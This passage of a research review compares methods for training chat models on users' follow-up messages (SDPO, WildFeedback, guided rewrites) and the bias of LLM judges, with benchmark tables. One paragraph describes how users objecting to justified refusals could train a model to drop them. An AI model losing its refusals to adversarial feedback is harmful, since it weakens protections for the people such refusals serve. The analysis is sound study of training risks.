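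The Bayesian assumption also gives the wrong result in the water example. People write "I said YES or NO only" after a long answer and almost never after a one-word answer, so by Bayes' rule the complaint would make the long answer more probable. For SDPO to work, the complaint must make the long answer less probable, which it does because the prompt presents it as guidance for an answer that is still to come. The proposition therefore gives SDPO little support, and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

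Users can also be wrong about how well a response worked. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. In one set of tasks, the customer couldn't see whether the model had done the job, and 80% of the attempts chosen for training were failures that the customer had thanked the model for. Kongsilp's training method differed from SDPO, but misplaced thanks could distort training with SDPO as well.

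### Messages that have nothing to do with the response

If a user changes the subject, the next message should contain no information about the quality of the model's previous answer. The two probabilities of each token will then be almost equal. A fall from 0.40 to 0.39, for example, gives an advantage of only −0.03. In principle, developers therefore don't need to detect feedback first.

The direct evidence is 24 example interactions in which Kleine Buening and colleagues coloured each token by its advantage under Qwen3-8B. In one, the user asked for a friendly email about a project and then wrote, "What is 27*4?" The advantages were close to zero throughout the email. In another, the user asked the model to rewrite a draft in a formal tone, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages. Some unrelated messages produced weakly positive advantages, mostly on tokens the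 model had been unsure about. Kleine Buening and colleagues add on their project page that nonsensical messages also leave the model almost unchanged.

These are illustrations, and the paper gives no average over a larger sample. An arithmetic question after an email is also an easy case. A new request that builds on a good answer is harder. If a user asks for the answer in French, a model given that message as guidance may assign a lower probability to every English word, although English was right the first time. Jin and colleagues count more than half of WildChat's follow-up messages as new requests. Nobody has measured how many of them would cause this error in SDPO.

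The formal email raises the same problem as the vegan pasta recipe. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the update to make the model more formal when users need help with work emails, but other users may prefer to open with "Hey".

### Training on WildFeedback

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested SDPO on Shi's WildFeedback dataset. About 14,000 of its 20,000 conversations had a follow-up message, and these gave around 50,000 triples, with each history cut to the last five messages. They trained four existing chat models, two from the Qwen3 family and two versions of Olmo3-7B, one that had been through SFT only and one that had also been through DPO.

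The table gives scores before and after training. Arena-Hard v2 has separate sections for hard prompts, mostly maths and coding, and for creative writing.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
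| Olmo3-7B, SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, by far the largest improvement, but lost 1.2 on hard prompts. Most of the other changes are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the gains of 0.2 to 1.3 points on it mean one to seven more correct answers.

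Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that SDPO works best when the original model can reliably interpret follow-up messages, and that smaller or less thoroughly trained models get a weaker signal. Qwen3-4B's losses on hard prompts fit this, but its large gain on AlpacaEval doesn't. The researchers also chose the learning rate by trying four values on Qwen3-4B, which may have favoured that model.

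The logged responses are off-policy data, which biases the objective. SDPO should learn from the model's own answers, but here it learns how to continue answers that other models began. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, derive a limit on the resulting error for a closely related objective:

error in the update ≤ 2G × D

G is the largest update any single position can cause. D ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the logged text differs from what the model would write. The limit is reassuring only if D is small, and the paper doesn't report D's value.

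Using only the tokens in the response is a shortcut, and the proof that it is accurate on average requires that the model in training chose those tokens. In a log, another model chose them. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the shortcut as unbiased for logged conversations too, but making it unbiased there would require drawing a fresh token from the current model at each position.

### Conversations nobody had selected

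SDPO itself uses no labels, but GPT-4 had already searched WildChat for feedback to create WildFeedback, which contains only about 3% of the original conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B on an equally large random sample of WildChat.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
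| WildFeedback | +2.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| Random WildChat | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

The random sample produced about half the gain on the first two benchmarks and almost none on the others. Training on it did little harm, which supports the claim that SDPO tolerates irrelevant messages. But selecting conversations that contain feedback evidently still helps, and that requires a detector.

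The only other training method in these experiments was SFT on the logged responses, which made Qwen3-4B much worse. SDPO's gains therefore don't come from copying those responses. The researchers didn't compare SDPO with KTO or with DPO on guided rewrites. They also didn't run a control that paired each response with a message from a different conversation. If the model improved just as much with mismatched messages, the gains would have little to do with what users wrote.

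### A rerun that made models worse

Li and colleagues ran SDPO as a baseline for their own method. They trained Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-14B on 15,000 examples from WildFB, the dataset of labelled reactions that Peng and colleagues built to train WildReward. The last column of the table shows how often WildReward scored a model's response above the one in the log. All results are averages of five runs.

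| Model | Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MMLU-Pro | Wins by WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| | SDPO | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 | 75.7 |
| | Selective version | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 | 77.5 |
| Ministral3-14B | None | 65.9 | 63.8 | 52.3 | 80.0 |
| | SDPO | 63.5 | 60.8 | 50.5 | 78.2 |
| | Selective version | 67.3 | 64.3 | 52.2 | 80.8 |

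SDPO lowered all eight scores, by 1.7 to 3.1 points, which is more than the variation between runs. Qwen3-8B lost about as much on AlpacaEval here as it had gained in the original study.

In their rerun, Li and colleagues kept the original learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, but used a different dataset and trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model. They also divided the loss by the length of each response and compared the full predictions at each position. Any of these changes could have affected the results, and researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method. Still, a method that developers could apply to any chat log should still work after changes like these, so the original gains look fragile.

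The selective version is part of Li and colleagues' own method. Before training, the model splits each user message into points and sorts them by their relation to the original request. For Qwen3-8B, about 19% of the points in WildFB were requirements for any correct answer, 43% were optional preferences, and 38% gave no reliable guidance. The selective version runs SDPO on the first group only. It also adds a penalty for drifting from the original model and uses a learning rate ten times higher, so the sorting may not be the only reason it did better.

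When Li and colleagues also included the optional preferences, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 47.0 to 44.6, close to its starting score. Ministral's rose slightly, from 64.3 to 64.6. Personal preferences may therefore harm some models more than others.

Plain SDPO did not work well with clearer feedback either. Li and colleagues also trained with simulated users. A language model judged these users' first feedback on a task to be specific, relevant and usable in 97% of cases, compared with 50% in WildFB. On a set of held-out tasks, SDPO changed Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 and Ministral's from 49.8 to 48.7.

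### What kind of hint works

SDPO relies on the extra message lowering the right probabilities. Kara and Ersoy (2026) tested this on maths problems in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, with hints from a stronger model in place of users' messages. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 problems, using as the hint either a complete correct solution or a critique that copied the correct steps of the model's attempt word for word and rewrote the wrong ones.

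On 30 test problems, the model got 35.8% of its answers right after training with critiques and 30.6% after training with complete solutions. The difference is uncertain because there were so few problems and the best checkpoint was chosen on the same 30, but the pattern of advantages helps explain it. Critiques produced negative advantages mainly around the mistakes, while complete solutions produced them almost everywhere, even when the model's attempt was entirely correct, because the solutions used different wording and a different approach.

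Kara and Ersoy also tried a critique that only stated that a step was correct, without repeating the step. The advantages on correct steps then became negative too. Users rarely copy out the parts of an answer they liked, so training on a message such as "the first half is fine, but fix the ending" might lower the probability of the first half as well. Kara and Ersoy didn't test users' messages, and short complaints about tone or format may have different effects from hints about a long calculation.

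Other work casts doubt on the original form of SDPO, which learns from correct solutions and error messages. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that its reported gains in coding came from testing on the same problems used for training. When they tested on new problems, SDPO lowered three models' scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while conventional reinforcement learning, which rewards programs that pass their tests, raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6.

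That flaw doesn't affect the WildFeedback results, because the benchmarks are separate from the conversations. But Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each update with the direction that would most improve results on new problems. For the Qwen3 models, SDPO's updates often pointed away from that direction. So predictions made with extra information aren't always a good target for a model that won't have that information.

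### Adapting to one user

SDPO's strongest results come from personalisation, where a preference can be right for the user who expressed it even if it shouldn't be applied to everyone. In these experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues used the online version, so the model learned from simulated users' reactions to its own answers.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B summarised posts for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. Qwen3-8B played the user and also judged the results on 256 new prompts. The trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. It did at least as well as the original model did when given the user's preferences in its prompt. In another run, the user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted.

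A longer experiment tested whether Qwen3-8B would forget earlier user preferences as new ones were added. It introduced three compatible preferences, 500 interactions apart, and the model largely kept the earlier ones. The simulated users had preferences such as disliking emojis or filler praise like "Good question." Smaller models were too unreliable to simulate these users, so Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both user and judge.

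These simulated users gave far more useful feedback than real users do. They were instructed to comment on every response, briefly and only about their stated preferences, whereas most people in WildChat move on without commenting on the answer. The judge was instructed to ignore factual correctness, so a summary could win by being short and casual even if it left out the main point.

Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) independently obtained similar results in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*. With three newer models and simulated feedback on writing style, self-distillation beat the original model in 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons, averaged over the first 250 interactions. They also trained models to use a user's earlier choices to predict which flight the user would prefer. Accuracy rose from about 41% to between 62% and 74%, depending on the model. This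 result is more convincing because marking a prediction right or wrong doesn't require an LLM judge.

Hwang and colleagues object that training on raw conversations leaves it unclear which preferences the model has learned. Their method keeps a written list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises it as evidence comes in. The user or developer can read the list to check what the model has inferred. With a running summary added, the method beat plain self-distillation in all nine of their comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.5 points.

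A model that learns from every message can also learn from users with bad intentions. If someone objects to a justified refusal, training on the objection will probably make the words of the refusal less likely, much as the uncorrected WildReward learned from annoyed users to score refusals low. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO cannot distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message, to guide how the model interprets it, but they have not tested this.

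## Whether the content of a complaint helps, and whether judges can tell

A strong model can often improve an old response without seeing the user's complaint, so it is fairer to compare a rewrite guided by the complaint with the same model's from-scratch rewrite than with the original response. Liu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison and concluded that the content of complaints is noisy and helps only sometimes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) reply that the feedback does help, but that LLM judges often fail to recognise the better response.

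### Two rewrites of the same response

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 responses from each of the two logs, choosing ones that their detector had marked as followed by a complaint. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each response twice, once guided by the complaint and once from scratch.

A reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3, then scored the responses, first with the request and the complaint as context and then with only the request. The table shows how often the first response in each comparison scored higher.

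| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch rewrite against the original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Guided rewrite against the original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Guided rewrite against from-scratch rewrite | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The guided rewrites lost narrowly to the from-scratch ones when the reward model was given the complaint, and heavily when it wasn't. In the second case, they lost more than half the time on WildChat even to the original responses, which came from older GPT models.

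Judges who see the complaint assess how well the rewrite suits the user who complained, while judges who don't see it assess how well the rewrite answers the request as written. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later asks for a vegan one, a vegan recipe is the better answer for that user, but a judge who knows only the original request has no reason to prefer it. Hiding the complaint can therefore put the guided rewrites at a disadvantage, but it matches what a model trained on them sees, which is the request without the complaint.

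Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini answer randomly chosen requests from scratch. The reward model scored its answers above the originals 88% of the time in both logs, close to the rates for responses that had apparently drawn complaints (86% and 90%). By this measure, the responses that had apparently drawn complaints weren't unusually bad. Either the reward model's scores didn't reflect what had annoyed the users, or many of the detected complaints weren't complaints.

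Another weakness is that neither the writer nor the reward model was given the earlier conversation. A writer answering "give me 20 more" from scratch has to guess what the user wanted 20 of, and a reward model given only those words as context has no basis for scoring the guess.

### Training on the rewrites

Liu and colleagues then used SFT to train Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on rewrites by GPT-4o-mini, with 20,000 conversations for each version. They trained each version five times and averaged the scores. As in their KTO experiment, GPT-4 judged the answers on MT-Bench and WildBench.

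| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random requests, from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complaints, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complaints, guided | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
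| WildChat, complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, complaints, guided | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, guided rewrites beat from-scratch rewrites of the same responses in three of four cases and tied in the other. With WildChat data, they raised Vicuna's score from 6.38 to 6.86, far more than the variation between runs. On WildBench, guided rewrites did worse than from-scratch rewrites in all four cases, by 4 to 20 points. Vicuna trained on guided rewrites scored below Vicuna without this training, although a stronger model had written every training example.

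Choosing requests that had drawn complaints didn't reliably help either. With responses rewritten from scratch, these requests gave better MT-Bench scores than random ones for Vicuna and worse ones for Mistral. The results show that this choice helped in two of four settings, although Liu and colleagues write that it helped in three. All eight MT-Bench differences from the random requests were statistically significant, but three, all for Mistral, were declines. Liu and colleagues still present these tests as confirmation that targeted corrections help.

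### Why the benchmarks might disagree

One of the two explanations Liu and colleagues offer is that targeted data helps with the easier tasks in MT-Bench but not with the harder ones in WildBench. This mostly describes the results, since it doesn't explain why guided rewrites should do worse than from-scratch rewrites by the same model.

Their other explanation is more convincing. WildBench's requests are detailed and clear, whereas a guided rewrite often adds something the user hadn't yet asked for. A model trained on such rewrites learns to guess what users want but haven't said. That may help with a short, open-ended question, but when the request already specifies exactly what the user wants, a guess can make the answer depart from the instructions. The reward model's scores fit this explanation, because guided rewrites did worst when they were scored against only the original request.

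Detection errors could produce the same pattern, since most of the messages that Liu's detector marked as complaints probably weren't complaints. Suppose a user asks how to say one sentence in Viennese dialect and then asks for another. If the detector marks the second request as a complaint, GPT-4o-mini may rewrite the first answer so that it translates the second sentence. The from-scratch rewrite avoids this error because it doesn't use the follow-up message. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of real complaints from the harm done by detection errors.

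*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) suggests that unreliable feedback can do a lot of damage. In its experiment, a model revised its answers to requests with checkable constraints. The original answers met 84% of the constraints. Revisions met 87% without any feedback and 90% with an exact list of the failures, but only 70% when the feedback came from an LLM judge that hadn't seen the instructions. Compared with revising without feedback, the exact list raised the score by 3 points and the judge's feedback lowered it by 17. A log of users' messages contains both correct and mistaken complaints, so even a modest share of mistaken ones could cancel the benefit of the rest. These figures come from a model's criticisms, though, and users' mistakes may do less harm.

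### Errors planted on purpose

In real conversations it is often unclear what a correct revision would look like. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore built a set of responses with known errors. They took 500 difficult requests from Arena-Hard v2, mostly about software, maths and logic, with answers by OpenAI's o3 model. They then had Gemini-3-Flash plant an error in each answer in four different ways, for 2,000 cases in total:

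- reversing a cause and its effect
- leaving out a crucial detail, such as the condition in a database command, so that it deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones
- replacing a name, number or software library with a plausible wrong one
- reversing the logic, for example by changing "true" to "false"

Gemini also wrote short, casual complaints about each error, like those a user might type on a phone. The most detailed version of each complaint gave the correction. People checked 64 of the altered answers and found that 92% were clearly wrong. For creative-writing requests, only 59% of 32 altered answers were clearly wrong, so the main results leave these requests out.

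For comparison, the researchers collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations, keeping only those that passed Gemini's filter for general relevance.

Gemini-3-Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revised every response twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Both revisions were based on the old response, whereas the writer of Liu's from-scratch rewrite had only the request. This tests the complaint more cleanly because the other inputs are the same, but it doesn't show whether a revision guided by the complaint is better than an answer written from scratch.

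A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, read the complaint and decided whether each revision had dealt with it.

| Cases | Gemini-3-Flash, unguided | Gemini-3-Flash, guided | Qwen3-8B, unguided | Qwen3-8B, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

The complaint helped both models in both settings, and helped the weaker model more. (The paper's text gives slightly different rates for Qwen on the planted errors, 42.7% and 77.9%, with a similar gap.) The results for Gemini suggest that a capable model can find most errors without help, so a user's complaint adds less.

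Even with the complaint, Qwen dealt with only about half of the real cases. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that models often fail to incorporate outside feedback fully. It ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes, but did not explain the problem. A guided rewrite may therefore fail even when the user is right and clear.

Less detailed complaints helped less. When the complaint named the problem but gave no correction, Qwen fixed about 66% of the errors and Gemini about 93%. For reversed causes and effects, telling Gemini only that it was wrong lowered its success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. This drop could be chance, since it comes from only about 100 requests, but a vague complaint can plausibly lead a model to change something that was already right.

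### When the judge prefers the unfixed response

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini-3.1-Pro compare the guided and unguided revisions directly. This time it saw the conversation up to the request but not the complaint. The last four rows cover only the cases where it had marked the guided revision as fixed and the unguided one as not fixed.

| Cases | Reviser | Prefers guided | Prefers unguided | Tie |
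|---|---|---|---|---|
| All planted errors | Gemini-3-Flash | 27.2% | 37.8% | 35.0% |
| All planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 34.3% | 14.5% |
| All real complaints | Gemini-3-Flash | 32.5% | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| All real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 51.8% | 13.2% |
| Planted, only guided fixed (205) | Gemini-3-Flash | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted, only guided fixed (574) | Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
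| Real, only guided fixed (215) | Gemini-3-Flash | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real, only guided fixed (274) | Qwen3-8B | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

In the first four rows, the judge may be right to prefer the unguided revision, because both revisions may have fixed the error and the unguided one may be better in other ways. In the last four, the judge should prefer the guided revision if the earlier verdicts were right. But for Gemini's revisions, it did so in only 54.6% of the planted cases and 34% of the real ones.

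Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge tends to miss the same errors as the reviser, so it often can't recognise a correction that a similar model could make only with help. They tested this by having Gemini-3-Flash judge Qwen's revisions. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly in 87.7% of the cases where it could fix the error without feedback, and in 72.2% of those where it had needed the complaint. Qwen also judged its own revisions less accurately than Gemini-3.1-Pro judged them (67.6% against 80.8%).

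Shared blind spots can't fully explain this. When the judge compared the original o3 answers with the altered ones, it preferred the originals about 98% of the time. It missed at most a few dozen of the planted errors, so it must have been able to recognise most of the 205 that Gemini-3-Flash fixed only with help. It made mistakes when the two responses also differed in other ways.

The revision instructions probably caused some of those differences. For the unguided version, the reviser had to look for "specific gaps, inaccuracies, or tone shifts". For the guided version, it had to identify how the response fell short of the feedback. The unguided edits were therefore broader, and may have made the response better organised or more complete even when they missed the planted error. Guided revisions more often improved the content and unguided ones more often improved the style, which supports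 this explanation.

The researchers tried to correct for this imbalance by starting with unguided revisions that still contained the error and revising each in two ways, with the complaint and without it. In 123 cases, only the version with the complaint fixed the error, but the judge preferred it just 34.2% of the time. This is some of the best evidence for a biased judge, because the errors were known and both responses had already had a general edit. However, the second round used the same two sets of instructions, so the unguided version was still edited more broadly.

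The bias also depends on which model writes the revisions, so a developer can't assume that a judge will underestimate the value of feedback by a fixed amount. In a smaller test where GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the revisions, the judge chose correctly in 95.2% of the cases where only the guided revision had fixed the error. There were probably a few dozen such cases.

### How reliable the real cases are

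The evidence from real conversations is much weaker, because it depends on the judge's verdicts about which revisions fixed the problem. Those verdicts agreed well with a person's on planted errors (kappa 0.81 over 94 cases), but much less on real complaints (kappa 0.24 over 63 cases). Kappa can be low when nearly all the answers are the same, so 0.24 doesn't give an exact error rate, but it is too low to treat the verdicts as the truth.

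Selecting cases by two uncertain verdicts makes the problem worse. Suppose that, out of 1,000 complaints, both revisions really fix the problem in 700 cases, neither does in 100, only the guided one does in 180, and only the unguided one does in 20. Suppose each verdict has a 15% chance of being wrong. The judge would then mark about 232 cases as fixed only by the guided revision, but only about 130 of them (56%) really would be. Kappa in this example would be about 0.6, well above the real figure.

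The 34% and 54% in the table therefore don't measure the judge's accuracy. When both revisions had fixed the problem, the judge could reasonably choose the unguided one.

The higher fix rates on real data are also hard to interpret because the judge read the user's complaint and checked whether the revision had followed it. A revision written to follow the complaint will do well on this test even if the user was wrong. Following the complaint makes the answer correct when the error was planted, but with real complaints, the rise from 70% to 89% mainly shows that Gemini did more of what users asked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only an approximation for real feedback.

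People did not check the judge's preferences between revisions either. The researchers tried this on a small scale and found it very hard, because the responses were long and covered many specialised subjects. So it is hard to know when the judge was wrong, and the difficulty suggests that ordinary users might miss some of the corrections.

Most importantly, Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model. They expect their findings to apply to training, but a better revision of one answer doesn't guarantee a better model. Judge bias doesn't easily explain Liu and colleagues' results. They used GPT-4 as the judge on both benchmarks, with the same instructions, and guided rewrites mostly raised the scores on one and lowered them on the other. A general bias against feedback should have lowered both, unless it applied mainly to long, detailed tasks.

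### Telling the judge what the user wanted

An obvious remedy is to show the judge the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not try this in their direct comparisons, but results from Liu's reward model suggest how much it might help. Adding the complaint to the model's input raised the guided rewrites' win rate from 19% to 48% on LMSYS and from 9% to 44% on WildChat, which removed most of their disadvantage but did not put them ahead.

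Shi and colleagues had found something similar when they built WildFeedback. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in 500 of their preference pairs. With no further information, it often chose the response from a model that had not been given the user's preferences. When they gave it GPT-4's summary of those preferences as a checklist, it more often chose the response written to satisfy them.

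They also used the checklist to test trained models on 540 requests from users whose conversations were not in the training data. The models received only the request, so they had to predict what the user would want. GPT-4 compared the answers of models trained on WildFeedback with those of models trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives the WildFeedback models' percentage of wins minus their percentage of losses.

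| Model | Who wrote the training responses | Lead without checklist | Lead with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | GPT-4 | 5.7 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 | GPT-4 | 6.7 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2 | GPT-4 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Phi 3 | Phi 3 | 10.9 | 22.6 |
| LLaMA 3 | LLaMA 3 | 8.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2 | Qwen 2 | 15.7 | 19.7 |

The checklist increased the lead every time, from about 9 points to 16 on average. This suggests the models had learned something about what users want that GPT-4 didn't reward by default. But the lead over the untrained models grew in three comparisons and shrank in three.

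The test somewhat favours WildFeedback. Shi and colleagues grouped similar requests and picked those with the most typical preferences, which a model trained on the same log is most likely to have learned. GPT-4 also wrote the summaries used to produce both the training data and the checklists, so a misreading of users could affect both. Even with a checklist, GPT-4 was not a very reliable judge. It agreed with the human verdicts 57% of the time (kappa 0.37), while the annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time (kappa 0.44).

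Kumar and colleagues provide independent evidence that the information a judge has can matter more than its ability. They had three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, decide whether statements matched a source document. Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. With the source, it was between 77.5% and 79.5%. Using a stronger judge may therefore not make up for leaving out what was wrong with the original response.

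But extra information can also mislead a judge. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct reference summary along with the source news story, it lost most of the precision it had gained from the source. A user's complaint could similarly make the judge focus on one detail and neglect the rest. For example, a judge told that the user wanted a vegan recipe may rate a bad recipe highly because it is vegan.

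### What is in dispute, and how to settle it

The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues accept that guided rewrites incorporate what users ask for, and their reward model, when given the complaint, scored these rewrites above the original responses at least 84% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that automatic judges often prefer responses written without feedback, but the two groups disagree about whether that preference is an error.

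Don-Yehiya and colleagues are more convincing when the complaint is about a factual mistake or a missing line of code. A correct answer is better for everyone, and the planted errors show that a strong judge can still prefer the wrong one. If the complaint is about length, tone or an unstated wish, the judge may be right that the rewrite answers the original request less well. Liu and colleagues used every detected complaint, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed those they considered personal, so the two studies tested different kinds of feedback.

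Neither study shows whether training on genuine, generally useful complaints makes a model better than the same training without them. Jin and colleagues trained models both ways. Guided rewrites had a clear advantage when the judge had the user's history, but almost none on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Their reward model filtered the rewrites, so it may have discarded valid corrections by scoring them too low.

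A decisive experiment would start with complaints that people with the relevant expertise had confirmed as both correct and useful to anyone with the same request. One model would then write four new responses to each request:

- a guided rewrite
- a revision that uses the old response but no complaint
- a from-scratch rewrite
- a revision guided by a complaint from an unrelated conversation

The last version would show whether any gain came simply from asking for a change. The researchers would train four copies of a recent chat model, one on each set of responses. They would keep the responses similar in length and would not filter them with a reward model.

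They would test the copies on requests from other users who had gone on to make a confirmed complaint. The models would see only the request. Experts, or programs where the answer can be checked automatically, would use a description of the fault to decide whether each new answer repeated it, without knowing which model had written the answer. A separate set of detailed requests that had drawn no complaints would show whether the training had made models worse at following clear instructions.

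If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, the model trained on guided rewrites should repeat fewer faults than the others, even if an ordinary LLM judge detects no improvement. If it repeats just as many as the model trained on from-scratch rewrites, the content of the complaints gave no benefit that lasted through training. If it does worse on the detailed requests even though every complaint was genuine, Liu's explanation about guessing at unstated wishes would be much more plausible.

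The test would need to be fairly large. If one model repeated the fault in 30% of cases and another in 25%, the researchers would need about 1,250 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 540 requests, the size of Shi's test set, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more.
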